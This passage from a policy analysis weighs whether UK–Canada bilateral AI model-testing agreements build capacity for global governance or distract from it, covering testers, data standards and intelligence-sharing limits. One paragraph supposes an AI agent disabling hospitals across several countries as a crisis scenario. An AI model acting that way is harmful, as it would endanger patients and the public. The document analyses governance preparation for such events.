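One view is that these agreements build the skills and trust that a global system would need. An international institution could not verify anything without testers, and few governments have many. Narayan said that the UK institute has over a hundred technical experts. Most of the countries that signed the Call have nothing comparable. If British testers train Canadian ones, and the two teams learn to reproduce each other's results, a future institution will have more people to recruit and a method that two national teams have already checked against each other.

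A less generous view is that governments sign bilateral deals because a global agreement is too difficult, and then present the deals as progress. Such deals are easy to make, they please both sides, and neither government has to change how it treats companies. They also have little effect on the main sources of risk, because an agreement between the UK and Canada can't stop a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou from releasing a dangerous model.

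The record of 2026 only weakly supports the idea that bilateral deals distract governments from larger ones. Of the four countries in the table that have an agreement with Britain, Canada and Norway signed both the September Call and the Paris Call, Australia signed the September Call, and the United States signed neither. Trump's general hostility to international control explains the US absence better than its 2024 memorandum with Britain does.

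The suspicion fits Britain better, since it has signed several bilateral agreements and did not join either appeal at its launch. But Burnham is also seeking a global agreement through the G20, which includes the countries whose consent matters most. His decision to stay outside the Call will look like sensible preparation if the Manchester Compact is substantive, but if the G20 produces only a vague statement of intent, Britain will have little more than its bilateral agreements.

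Bilateral agreements also become unwieldy as more countries take part. Twenty governments would need 190 agreements to link every pair, and testers could end up with many slightly different methods. One common agreement would avoid this. The usefulness of the British–Canadian work therefore depends on whether other countries can adopt it without starting again.

How easily the partnership's work can be extended to other countries depends on the subject. A standard for recording training data is public, so Norway or Kenya could copy it once it is published. Methods for testing models are partly public. Intelligence about a dangerous model is the hardest to extend, because the Five Eyes rules that make Britain willing to send Canada a report also prevent Canada from passing it on. Better sharing between the two countries could therefore protect both of them while leaving most of the Call's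 signatories as poorly informed as before.

Rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only after a crisis, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper that Krasodomski co-wrote. If so, the two institutes' work beforehand is more valuable than it looks. If an AI agent disabled hospitals in several countries, for example, leaders would want to know within days which model was responsible and whether other models could do the same. They would have to rely on the tests, contacts and secure channels that already existed.

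A crisis could also push governments back towards their closest allies, whose officials they already know how to reach. Britain and Canada could guard against this with little effort by inviting a third country to their first coordinated evaluation. Kenya would be a good choice because it belongs to the testing network and signed the Call, but has no documented experience of running models in the network's joint exercises.
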